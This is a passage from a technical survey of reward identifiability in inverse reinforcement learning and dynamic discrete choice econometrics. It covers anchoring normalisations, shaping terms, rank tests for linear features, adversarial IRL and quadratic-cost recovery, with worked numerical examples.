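A subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost are the same policy in the true model. The three models give the same predictions for the subsidy but different predictions for the cut. If the estimated entry cost is −0.5, a 10% cut is a small tax, and the model predicts less entry. If the estimate is 113.5, the cut is worth 11.35, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. At medium demand, this model gives an active firm a 0.4% chance of staying, while the true probability is 69.6%.

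The errors in the firm's value are just as large. For a firm outside the market when demand is low, the cut raises the value by 5.5, but the model without scrap value predicts a loss of 0.3 and the model without fixed costs predicts a gain of 89.8.

Changing the transitions does no harm in one version of this example. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues make high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period, all three models correctly predict an entry probability of 87.0%. The researchers assume that the analyst knows how profit depends on demand and that the unknown costs do not depend on demand. The remaining potential therefore depends only on whether the firm was active in the previous period, and the change does not affect how the firm's own choice determines whether it is active.

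### Crops and fallow land

In the second case, Kalouptsidi and colleagues use real data to study whether owners of American fields plant crops. The satellite records cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and 132 counties from 2008 to 2013. The state includes the number of years since the field last had crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott set the unobserved part of the reward for not planting to zero in every state, which makes not planting the anchor.

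To test this, they estimate the model again without the anchor, using the prices at which fields were sold. If a field's price equals the discounted value of owning it, prices provide direct evidence about V, which behaviour does not determine. With the new estimates, they reject the hypothesis that the anchor's reward is zero in every state.

They also reverse the estimated effect of resting a field on the cost of planting. With the anchor, planting costs an average of $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 if it didn't. With the sale prices, the figures are $1,229 and $1,119, so planting costs slightly less after a year of rest. This is more plausible, since rest lets the soil recover nutrients. The estimates are imprecise, though, and their confidence intervals overlap.

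Kalouptsidi and colleagues then use both models to predict the effects of two changes. One is a lasting 10% rise in the return from crops, which the analyst can measure. Both models give the same long-run elasticity of 0.57. The other imitates a tax on fertiliser, by raising the cost of replanting without a break by 10% of what a year's rest would save. The anchored model predicts 32% more cropland in the long run, and the model with sale prices predicts 16% less. In the anchored model, a year's rest saves nothing and makes planting dearer, so the "tax" becomes a subsidy. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign from this description. The reported results fit the description, so this looks like a slip.)

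The land prices also rely on an assumption, since equating a sale price with V requires a simple model of the land market. The study shows that the convention decides the sign of the prediction, but its evidence for the negative sign depends on how accurate that model is.

Research on exporters shows a similar dependence. A 2007 study by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout compared three export subsidies, assuming among other things that fixed costs and scrap values are zero. It found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry the lowest. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, get the same ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values do not vary between states. If they may vary, subsidising entry could be the best of the three.

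### When the agent can end the task

As the offset in Ng and Russell's programme showed, adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour when the agent can end the task. If the task ends after T steps, a constant c adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, an amount that depends on T. An agent that can influence T therefore has a reason to prolong the task if c is positive and to end it early if c is negative.

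Conventions introduce such offsets by accident. For example, every entry of the log-policy reward is negative. Consider an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 that can quit the two-state example at any step and gets no reward or entropy bonus afterwards. It quits with probability 0.16 at every step under the log-policy reward, but with probability of about four in a million at A under the true reward.

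Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described this problem in adversarial imitation learning in 2019. GAIL's reward, which is −log D in the notation of the previous section, is always positive, so it favours longer episodes whether or not the expert's task calls for them. A reward that is always negative favours ending early. To fix this, they also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero.

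If the expert could have quit, and quitting were worth zero in every state, its behaviour would determine the offset. Q(s,quit) would be 0, so the relation λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) would give V(s) = −λ log π(quit|s), leaving no freedom. But a zero value for quitting is again an assumption about an anchor, and it is false for the firm with equipment to sell. The method also needs a lot of data, since an observer of the two-state expert would have to estimate a quitting probability of four in a million.

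### One-step choices and language models

If choices have no effect on later states, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) plus a number that depends only on the state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) note that more counterfactuals are identified in this case, because conditions on the transitions no longer matter. Predictions that depend on the level of the reward are still not identified.

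Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this case to train language models. The state is a prompt x, the action is a complete answer y, and the data are people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The method assumes that the trained model π maximises a reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the original model π₀. The reward is then

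r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. The method also assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term with Z(x) cancels from that difference, so training never has to compute it.

Dropping the term that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it can affect comparisons between answers to different prompts. Suppose a company sends every answer with a reward below 2 to a human reviewer. If it added 3 to the rewards of all answers to one prompt, the rewards would fit people's choices equally well, but the reviewer might see fewer of those answers.

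## What does restricting the reward to a family of functions settle?

Many analysts look for the reward only within a chosen family, such as weighted sums of known features or quadratic functions. If the expert is noisy, its behaviour determines a single reward in the family exactly when no two members differ by a shaping term. For weighted sums of features, an analyst can check this with linear algebra before observing the expert. The analyst can recover the true reward only if the family contains it, and often can't tell from the expert's behaviour when the family doesn't.

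### A rank test for linear features

Suppose that r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ lists known features of the state and action and w lists unknown weights. Let F be the matrix with one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, so that the reward is Fw. Shaping terms have a matrix too. Let U have one column per state, with the entry in row (s,a) and column x equal to 1 if s = x and 0 otherwise, minus γp(x|s,a). Multiplying U by a potential Φ gives the shaping term Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]. In the two-state example U is

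| | Column A | Column B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.9 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, move | −0.9 | 1 |

For an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature, the weights w and w + d predict the same behaviour exactly when Fd = UΦ for some Φ. If Fd is zero, some features are redundant and the reward is the same either way. Otherwise the two rewards differ by a shaping term, which is a constant if Φ is the same in every state. The weights are therefore unique exactly when all the columns of F and U are linearly independent, that is, when

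rank [F, U] = number of features + number of states.

(The columns of U are always independent of each other, because Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] in every state forces Φ to be zero.)

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of this test for experts who must respect safety limits. Each limit adds a column to U. An expert who must keep some danger below a limit acts as if the danger reduced its reward, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it is obeying a limit or dislikes the danger. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives linear-algebraic conditions for several notions of identifiability in tasks of fixed length.

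The next table applies the test to the noisy expert with λ = 1, whose true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A.

| Features | Rank of [F, U] | Rank needed | Weights that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| In A, in B | 3 | 4 | (c, 1 + c) for any c |
| In B, moving | 4 | 4 | (1, 0) |
| In B, moving, leaving A | 4 | 5 | (1 + t, 9t, −18t) for any t |

Adding a feature for A lets the family represent constant rewards, so the level of the reward is no longer fixed. This is harmless in a task that never ends. Adding a feature for leaving A is more harmful, because the family can then represent the same misleading reward that resulted from using "stay" as the anchor. With t = −1, being in B adds 0, moving adds −9 and leaving A adds 18, so the reward is 9 for leaving A, −9 for leaving B and 0 for staying in either state.

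The matrices have four rows, so a third feature was bound to fail. With n states and k actions, at most n(k − 1) features can pass the test.

A similar condition applies to single decisions. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a decision-maker who minimises a weighted sum of known functions, such as squared distances from known targets. If the targets are 0 and 10 on a line, the weights sum to one and the decision-maker chooses 4, the weights must be 0.6 on 0 and 0.4 on 10. If 5 is also a possible target, a weight of 0.2 on 0 and 0.8 on 5 fits equally well, and seeing the same choice again doesn't show which weights are right.

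When the observer has to estimate the transitions, a small error can change the test's result. Suppose the only feature is column B of U, so its weight can take any value. An observer who wrongly believes that 1% of moves fail computes a slightly different U, and the feature passes the test. The inferred weight then depends on the observer's mistake. Checking how close any combination of features comes to a shaping term is safer than relying on the rank alone.

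The test also assumes that the expert visits every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that rewards are arbitrary in states the expert never visits, so both matrices should leave out the rows for state-action pairs in those states. Suppose we add a state C that the expert never enters. If C has its own feature, the remaining entries in that feature's column are all zero, so its weight can take any value. If B and C instead share a feature, such as containing food, the family assigns them the same reward. Shared features let us make predictions about new places, but we can't confirm from the expert's behaviour that it values food in C as much as in B.

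### When can behaviour contradict the family?

A family with fewer than n(k − 1) weights can't fit every policy, so the data can sometimes show that the family is wrong. If "in B" is the only feature, every weight makes the expert as likely to move at A as to stay at B. Suppose the effort of moving lowers the expert's reward by 0.5. The expert then moves at A with probability 0.652 and stays at B with probability 0.836, which no weight can reproduce. The same mistake could not be detected from an optimal expert's behavior.

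Even here, the observer learns only that some assumption is wrong. The family of reward functions may be too small, or the expert may not choose according to the entropy model.

A family that passes the rank test with exactly n(k − 1) weights fits every policy that gives each action a positive probability. The family and the shaping terms together cover all possible rewards, so behaviour in one environment can never rule the family out. Choosing an anchor action gives such a family, with one weight in each state for each of the other actions.

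Another family uses the features "in B" and "moving". Suppose the true reward is 1 in B, with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving A and none for leaving B. The best fit in the family is a reward of 0.97 for being in B and a penalty of 0.25 for every move, and it matches the expert's behavior exactly. The family can't penalize only one direction, so the fit splits the penalty between both. If the door out of A is blocked and the true penalty still applies to each attempt, the expert chooses "move" in A with probability 0.38, while the inferred reward predicts 0.44.

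Removing the feature for moving would make the family testable again but less likely to contain the true reward. So the features that the data can best rule out are not always the ones an analyst would want to use.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may differ from step to step. They consider two assumptions that reduce the ambiguity: that the reward seldom changes, and that a small number of features can represent it.

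The first assumption, that the reward stays the same over time, can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the noisy expert in the two-state example acts for two steps, and the observer sees its action probabilities at each. If the reward may change between steps, each state has a free potential at each step, so four numbers are free. If the reward stays the same, the only freedom left is to add a constant to every reward. The last choice has no future consequences, so it reveals the difference between the two immediate rewards in each state. The first choice also depends on where the action leads, so it reveals how much better it is to be in B than in A.

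### Narrow families of costs

Pauwels and colleagues point out that a very restricted family can exclude spurious costs simply because it doesn't contain them. In their example, an agent travels along a line to a target at 0, at a speed of at most 1. Its cost per unit of time is 1 + (α/2)u², where u is its velocity and α ≥ 0 is unknown. The constant term is always 1, so the zero cost is not in this family. Neither is the degenerate cost −2xu from earlier.

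The cost of travelling a distance D at speed v is D(1/v + αv/2), which is lowest at v = √(2/α), or at the speed limit of 1 if α is below 2. An observed speed of 0.5 therefore gives α = 8. If an agent travels at the speed limit, we can infer only that α is between 0 and 2. An agent that changes speed on the way is not optimal under any reward in the family.

The same narrowness can exclude the true cost. Suppose the true cost is 1 + (16/3)u⁴. The agent's best speed is still 0.5, so the observer infers α = 8 and fits the behavior perfectly. If time became twice as costly, the inferred cost would predict a speed of 0.71, but the agent would travel at 0.59. Pauwels and colleagues acknowledge that such families may be too restrictive in practice, which is why they developed the integral constraint.

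Rouot and Lasserre restrict the cost to the sum of a polynomial in the state and a polynomial in the control, both of low degree and each a sum of squares. On four test problems they recovered the true cost exactly, without the penalty on the coefficients that Pauwels and colleagues had needed. But exact recovery is possible only if the family contains the true cost, so these tests don't show what happens when the true cost is outside the family.

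For that case, Rouot and Lasserre suggest checking how far the optimality conditions are violated. If the violation stays relatively high as the computation becomes more accurate, the family is probably too small. A low violation doesn't show that the family is right. In another of their examples, an agent in a disc of radius 1 wants to reach the edge, and its cost per unit of time is ‖x‖^p, where ‖x‖ is its distance from the centre. The best plan is to head straight outwards, whatever the value of p. Polynomials up to degree four include the costs for p = 0, 2 and 4, and all three explain the agent's behaviour perfectly. If a wall blocked the direct route, an agent with p = 0 would take the shortest way round, while one with p = 4 might accept a longer path to stay near the centre.

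A limit on the degree also protects against fitting only the sample. Pauwels and colleagues can explain any N sampled points with a polynomial of degree 4N. For 100 points that is degree 400, but they used degree 16 in an experiment with that many points. They prove that, for a fixed degree, a cost that explains the sample also nearly explains the behaviour it was drawn from, with an extra error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This bound applies to every cost that fits the sample, so it doesn't help the observer choose among them.

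### Quadratic costs in linear systems

Control engineers often assume that the system is linear and the cost quadratic. Take the system x' = x + u, where x is the distance from a target and u is the control. The cost per step is qx² + Ru², without discounting or an end time. The best control is u = −kx, where k is called the feedback gain. The total future cost is px², and the two equations

p = q + pR/(R + p) and k = p/(R + p)

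give q/R = k²/(1 − k).

An expert with q = 0.5 and R = 1 has a gain of 0.5, so it halves its distance from the target at each step. Any other pair with q = R/2, such as q = 5 and R = 10, gives the same gain. Setting R = 1 is therefore a normalisation here, and the gain then determines q.

This works because the family has no cross term xu. Any quadratic cost that explains a gain of 0.5 has the form

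v(x² − (x + u)²) + m(u + 0.5x)².

The first part is a shaping term with potential vx². The second is the gap, which is zero when the expert follows its rule. The coefficient of xu is m − 2v, so if the family excludes cross terms, v must equal m/2 and only the scale of the cost remains undetermined. If the family allows a cross term, the expert's rule is also optimal for the cost 0.5x² + xu + 1.5u². If the control then becomes half as effective, so that x' = x + 0.5u, the optimal gain is 0.59 under the original cost and 0.54 under this one.

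With more state variables, fixing R isn't enough to determine the reward, even without cross terms. Sun and Jia (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control*, simulate a system with two state variables and one control. The expert's true state-weight matrix Q gives each variable a weight of 5, with no interaction between them. Sun and Jia ran their algorithm with R set to its true value of 1 and got these results.

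| | First weight | Second weight | Interaction | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1.828, −3.465 |
| Recovered | 1.20 | 5.16 | 2.31 | −1.824, −3.456 |

The gains are almost the same, but the recovered costs suggest that the expert cares much less about the first variable than the second. Q has three unknown numbers and the gain has only two, so the matrices that fit form a line. Requiring the interaction to be zero would select the true matrix, but that adds an assumption about the expert.

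The algorithm's starting guess also affects the answer. Sun and Jia started with 0.2 for each variable. They show that the algorithm stops changing Q once the gain matches the expert's, so it would have stayed at the true matrix if it had started there.

A task that ends after a fixed number of steps provides more equations, because the gain changes near the end. In the one-dimensional example, if the final position also carries a penalty of 0.5x², the last three gains are 0.49, 0.45 and 0.33. Li and colleagues prove their result on recovering Q and R up to a common factor in this setting, assuming that the final state has the same weight as the earlier ones. They also recover an unknown target, but only in the directions where missing it is penalized. If Q puts no weight on one coordinate, the target for that coordinate could be anything.

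*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) simplifies its version by setting R to the identity matrix. With one control, this fixes only the scale. With several, it also assumes that all controls carry the same penalty. Suppose two motors have the same effect on a system, but the true R penalizes the second four times as heavily. The expert then uses the first motor four times as much, whereas the assumed R predicts equal use, so in this case the error would be detectable from the data.

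### Neural-network rewards

A sufficiently large neural network can approximate any reward, including every shaping term, so using one brings back the full ambiguity. Training then returns one of the many rewards that fit the observed behavior, and which one it returns depends partly on the network's architecture and initial weights.

The simplest flexible reward model has one parameter for each state-action pair. Adding a shaping term doesn't change how well the reward fits, so the slope of the fit is zero in every shaping direction. Gradient training therefore never moves in those directions, and any shaping term in the starting reward is still there at the end.

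The next table shows the rewards this training reaches for the noisy two-state expert if it continues until the fit is exact. The third row uses a different model, b(s) + c(s,a), with both parts starting at zero. This model can also represent every reward, but b learns a hundred times as fast as c. The last column repeats the earlier test of blocking the door out of A.

| Model and starting reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | "Move" at A with door blocked |
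| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One parameter per pair, from zero | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| One parameter per pair, from 1, 10, 0, −9 | 0.53 | 10.02 | 0.47 | −9.02 | 0.9999 |
| Fast state part, from zero | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

All four rewards predict the expert's original behaviour exactly. The model in the third row predicts the response to the blocked door correctly because it favours rewards that depend on the state, and the true reward happens to be one. For the expert who pays a toll to leave A, it would predict about 0.44 instead of 0.38, the same error as the family with a cost for moving. A preference built into the training therefore acts like a restriction, but it is harder to notice because the model can represent the true reward.

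Stopping training early also affects the gaps. A reward of zero has none, so training that starts there and stops before the fit is complete will usually return gaps that are too small.

This would explain why the fits in Cao and colleagues' numerical test missed the true reward. Large networks raise the same problem, and the usual measures of success don't detect it. For example, many rewards could achieve the same win rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment with a small language model.

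A more direct check would be to train several networks from different starting points and compare their predictions for a changed environment. If the predictions differ, the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because networks with the same architecture may make the same error.

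## When is a reward that depends only on the state recoverable?

If a noisy expert's reward depends only on the state, the expert's behaviour usually determines it up to an added constant. The exceptions are environments where the expert's choices have too little influence on which state comes next, so a state-only reward can be badly wrong and still explain every choice.

### A condition on the transitions

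Two rewards produce the same behaviour in a noisy expert exactly when they differ by a shaping term Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a]. If both rewards depend only on the state, so does their difference. The only part of the shaping term that could vary with the action is the expectation, so

E[Φ(s')|s,a] must be the same for every action a, in every state s.

Any Φ that meets this condition gives another state-only reward that fits the data. If only constant functions meet it, the reward is recoverable up to a constant.

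In the two-state example, staying in A leads to Φ(A) and moving leads to Φ(B), so the condition forces Φ(A) = Φ(B). The immediate reward is the same for both actions, so the observed gap of 0.9 must equal 0.9·(V(B) − V(A)), which means V(B) exceeds V(A) by 1. Both states offer the same two destinations, so the observer can conclude that r(B) also exceeds r(A) by 1. An optimal expert would have revealed only that r(B) is at least r(A).

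Cao and colleagues give a condition for recovering action-independent rewards, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns it into a rank test. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state and each action other than the first. Each row is the first action's transition probabilities from that state minus the other action's. With n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank n − 1. The example has two states, and its rows, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have rank 1, so its reward is recoverable up to a constant.

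With two actions, each state has only one row, so there can be at most one state where the choice of action doesn't affect the next state.

### A system that alternates whatever the agent does

Suppose a courier spends each day in one of two towns and each night in one of two hotels. The courier chooses which town and which hotel, but day always follows night. Let Φ be +1 in both towns and −1 in both hotels. Every action in a town leads to a potential of −1 and every action in a hotel leads to +1, so the condition holds even though Φ is not constant. The shaping term is

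- 1 − 0.9 × (−1) = 1.9 in the towns
- −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9 in the hotels.

Adding or subtracting this state-only reward changes none of the courier's choices, so an observer can't tell whether the courier loves or hates days. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping leaves a noisy agent's policy unchanged even if the agent is also penalized for departing from some habitual policy. The same ambiguity would therefore remain for a courier with habits.

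The same thing happens whenever the agent can't influence how part of the state changes, such as the weather. Any reward that depends only on the weather is a shaping term, with Φ equal to the discounted total of that reward. A farmer's choices can show how rain affects the value of planting, but not how much the farmer enjoys rain. The rank-test paper proves that no number of experts can reveal this enjoyment if they can't influence the weather in any environment.

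The ambiguity matters once the agent gains some control. If the courier could make a day last as long as it liked, the added reward would be worth 19 to a courier that never let the day end and 1 to one that kept alternating between day and night.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exclude alternating systems with a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and links chain together. The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. The two towns are linked, and so are the two hotels, but no chain connects a town to a hotel. Fu and colleagues point out that adding an option to stay put in every state of a connected system is enough to satisfy the condition. (One of their own illustrations fails it. An agent there goes from S to A or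 B and then always back to S, so it alternates between S and the other two states.)

### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning splits the reward

In the simplest form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, the reward inside the classifier (called the discriminator) ends up as log π(a|s). Fu and colleagues replace this reward with a score made of two functions of the state:

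f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to become the reward and h the potential. The learner's own reward is the discriminator's log-odds that a transition came from the expert, which equal f − log π(a|s), where π is the learner's policy. The learner therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as the noisy expert does when λ = 1.

As in the simplest form, f must equal log π(a|s) once the learner matches the expert. With deterministic transitions and a state-only true reward, log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Write Δ for h − V. Setting the two expressions equal gives

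g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s') for every possible next state s'.

The left side doesn't depend on s', so Δ has the same value at all states that can follow s. If every state is linked to every other, Δ is a constant c. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, so the method recovers the reward up to a constant.

In the two-state example, g could be 0 in A and 1 in B, with h equal to the soft values 12.41 and 13.41. The score for moving from A is then 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, which matches the logarithm of the move's probability, 0.711.

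Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that only a state-only reward can give the right policy under all transitions. This is true of rewards that are functions of the state and action, but not of rewards that also take the actual next state as an input. With such a reward, the term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is computed from the next state that the new transitions produce, so the theorem of Adamczyk and colleagues applies in the new environment too. After exact convergence, an agent trained on f in a new environment would behave just as it would under g. A shaping term transfers badly when the old transitions are built into it.

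### What goes wrong without each condition

Kang shows that the recovery theorem needs all of its conditions. If g may depend on the action, h can be any function, because setting g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s) always makes the score g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s) equal log π(a|s). When h is zero, g is the log-policy reward.

If no action leads to a state C, h(C) never enters the discriminator as the potential of a next state. Training determines only the difference g(C) − h(C), so the reward in C can take any value, even if the expert sometimes starts there.

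Without exact convergence, the score partly reflects the learner's current mistakes. Fu and colleagues saw this in practice when rewards from the end of training proved hard to optimise from scratch, because they had adapted to the latest policy and lost the signal they had given earlier ones. To reduce the problem, the researchers also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

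Random transitions cause two problems. First, the discriminator may be unable to represent the correct score. Suppose that in the two-state example each action has a 20% chance of leading to the other action's destination. The rank test still succeeds, and the expert now heads for B with probability 0.63. But either action can lead to either state, and the score must equal log π(a|s) whichever state follows. This requires h(A) = h(B), so the score is the same for both actions even though the expert's probabilities differ.

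So no choice of g and h can match the expert exactly. If the learner already imitated the expert perfectly, the best-fitting discriminator would put r(B) − r(A) at about 0.35 instead of 1. An agent fully trained on that reward would head for B only 55% of the time, so training would pull the learner away from the expert. Kang describes a 2024 fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with an estimate of its average over the possible next states. In this example, an accurate estimate would make the true reward representable again.

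The repair doesn't help when the expert's behaviour doesn't determine the reward. For example, a system might have three states called low, middle and high. From any of them, a safe action leads to middle, and a risky action leads to low or high with equal probability. All three states are linked, so the system is decomposable. Yet a reward of −1 in low, 0 in middle and 1 in high has no effect on behaviour, because its average is zero after either action. The expert chooses between safe and risky at random, as it would under the zero reward or under the same reward with its sign reversed. From its choices, we can infer only how the reward in middle compares with the average of the rewards in low and high.

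Adding an action that leads straight to the state high distinguishes two experts whose earlier behaviour was indistinguishable. An expert who likes high chooses the new action 55% of the time, and an expert who dislikes high by the same amount chooses it 17% of the time.

This example contradicts Fu and colleagues' general theorem, which assumes decomposability but not deterministic transitions. In the proof, they infer that all possible next states have the same potential, but equal behaviour requires only that the average potentials agree. Kang calls the missing requirement a completeness condition on the transitions. In a finite problem, this condition is the rank test above.

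### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested their method in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The rank test has 48 rows here and needs only 15 independent ones, so random transitions will almost always pass. The method recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action. When they changed the transitions and trained new policies on both rewards, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the other led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

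In a maze task, they moved a wall between training and testing, so that an agent had to go round the other side to reach the goal. Only agents trained on the state-only version of their reward did so consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it needed a new gait. A policy trained on their state-only reward made the ant crawl forwards, but it scored only 130.3 on average over five runs, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one copied from the intact ant.

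A state-only reward wasn't sufficient. A rival adversarial method that judges whole trajectories scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action one. Fu and colleagues report that this method had trouble learning even the original task, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of restricting the reward to states. The comparison between methods is also confounded, because their own g was a linear function while the rival's discriminator was a small neural network. Comparing the state-only and state-action versions of their own method therefore gives better evidence.

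### Passing the test by a small margin

The rank test is pass or fail, but with finite data the size of the effect also matters. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-state example in which a state-only reward with the wrong sign fits almost perfectly. The true reward is again 1 in B and 0 in A, and there are experts in two environments. In one, actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random under any state-only reward. In the other, the only effect is that one action in A raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β.

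Any β above zero satisfies the condition, so with unlimited data the observer would recover the reward. But if β is 0.01, the expert chooses the better action in A with probability 0.502. The observer would then need about 200,000 visits to A to get the sign of the reward right 98% of the time, and four times as many if β were halved.

The paper then moves the agent to an environment where it can leave A whenever it likes and never has to leave B. A noisy agent with the true reward leaves A with probability 0.79 at each step, and one with the reversed reward does so with probability 0.04. The mistake costs 4.81 in discounted rewards and entropy bonuses. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in B instead of A, which would make the loss about 1.1. The reported figure fits a choice in A, so this looks like a misprint.)

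Using a single expert is safer when the new environment resembles the old one. The same paper bounds the loss by a quantity that shrinks as the shaping terms of the two environments become more alike. Its bounds apply to rewards in general, and it leaves to future work how much restricting rewards to a narrower class would help.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how much an environment reveals about each direction in which the reward could change. It uses the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the reward's weights. High curvature means that a small change in the reward visibly changes behaviour, so fewer demonstrations are needed. With zero curvature, no number of demonstrations is enough. In the example with β, the curvature is positive but tiny. (Its method uses this measure to choose environments, which a later section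 takes up.)

### When effort or means matter

All these results assume that the true reward is state-only. If each move also takes effort that lowers the two-state expert's reward by 0.5, no state-only reward fits its choices exactly, as the previous section showed. The best state-only fit to a long record predicts that the expert heads for B with probability 0.80 from either state. The inferred reward difference between B and A is then 1.53 instead of 1, because the fit treats reluctance to move as a stronger preference for B.

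This error changes predictions that shaping would not change. Suppose the expert receives an extra reward of 1.2 for every step it spends in A. The expert now prefers A and spends 43% of its time in B. Under the inferred reward, B would still be better by 0.33, and the expert would spend 57% of its time there.

An observer of this expert could notice the poor fit, but it may be harder to notice in problems with more states. With n states and two actions, behaviour consists of n probabilities, and a state-only reward has n − 1 differences that can be adjusted to match them. The data can therefore violate only one equation, whether there are two states or a hundred. The restriction is easier to test when there are more actions.

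Fu and colleagues compared the two versions of their method on standard control tasks without transfer, where higher scores are better. The results give some idea of how much restricting the reward to the state lowers performance in practice.

| Task | State-action reward | State-only reward | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
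| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state hurt performance little on three tasks but halved the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The usual version of that task penalises control effort, which a state-only reward can't represent. Fu and colleagues don't test whether this explains the drop.

Some experts also care how they reach a result. A negotiator who refuses to lie might end up with the same contract as one who lies, and a reward that depends only on the contract would be the same for both. An analyst could try to keep the restriction by including the last action in the state. In the two-state example, this gives four states. From A, the agent can reach "A after staying" or "B after moving". From B, it can reach "B after staying" or "A after moving". No chain links the first pair to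 the second, so each pair can have its own potential, which brings back the two free numbers that the restriction was meant to remove.

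## What do shape constraints and priors add?

A shape constraint limits the form of the reward, for example by requiring that it never be negative. Most shape constraints allow the zero reward and leave the scale free, though some exclude many shaping terms. A prior gives every candidate reward a probability before the observer sees any behaviour. It can single out one of the rewards that fit, but if two rewards predict the same behaviour, more data does not change their relative probabilities.

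### Non-negative and monotone rewards

If the expert is optimal, requiring rewards to be non-negative, rewards to never fall as some feature rises, or costs to be convex neither rules out the zero reward nor fixes the scale. Each property survives multiplication by zero or any positive number, and the rewards that meet such a constraint form a closed cone. An optimal expert's feasible set is also a closed cone, so the intersection of the two sets is one too, and it contains zero and every positive multiple of its members. Observing a noisy expert with a known temperature rules out the zero reward and fixes the scale, with or without the constraint.

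In a finite task that never ends, non-negativity excludes no preferences at all, because adding a large enough constant makes any reward non-negative. The shaped reward from the first section, 1, 10, 1 and −8, becomes 9, 18, 9 and 0. Zhu and colleagues suggest the constraint only for analysts who already know that the reward is non-negative. If the agent can quit at any time, and gets nothing for quitting or afterwards, the constraint is a real restriction. Quitting is then never better than carrying on, so no non-negative reward can represent an expert who quits because carrying on is unpleasant. (A non-negative reward can still represent an expert who hurries out of a maze, by paying 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 for everything else.)

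Requiring the reward to be monotonically non-decreasing in a feature still allows every constant reward. In the example with three rooms in a row, suppose the reward may not fall from left to right. All three nonzero reward functions that Ng and Russell's programme returned, at different penalty weights, meet this constraint. It excludes the reward function with values 0.5, 0 and 1 from left to right, which also explains an expert who always goes right.

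If the reward may depend on the action, some shaping terms are monotone too. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 in the three rooms, the shaping term is −0.9, −0.8 and 0.2 for going right and 0, 1 and 1.1 for going left. Both sequences rise, so adding any positive multiple of this term to a monotone reward keeps it monotone.

A constraint on how the reward varies with the action can rule out much more. Suppose the observer of the noisy two-state expert knows that moving may take effort but is never pleasant in itself. The log-odds of moving at A are 0.9, which equals the immediate reward for moving minus that for staying, plus 0.9·(V(B) − V(A)). At B the log-odds are −0.9, and the same equation holds with V(A) and V(B) swapped. Adding the two equations cancels the values, so the two differences in immediate reward sum to zero. Since neither can be positive, both are zero, and the observer recovers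 the true reward up to a constant.

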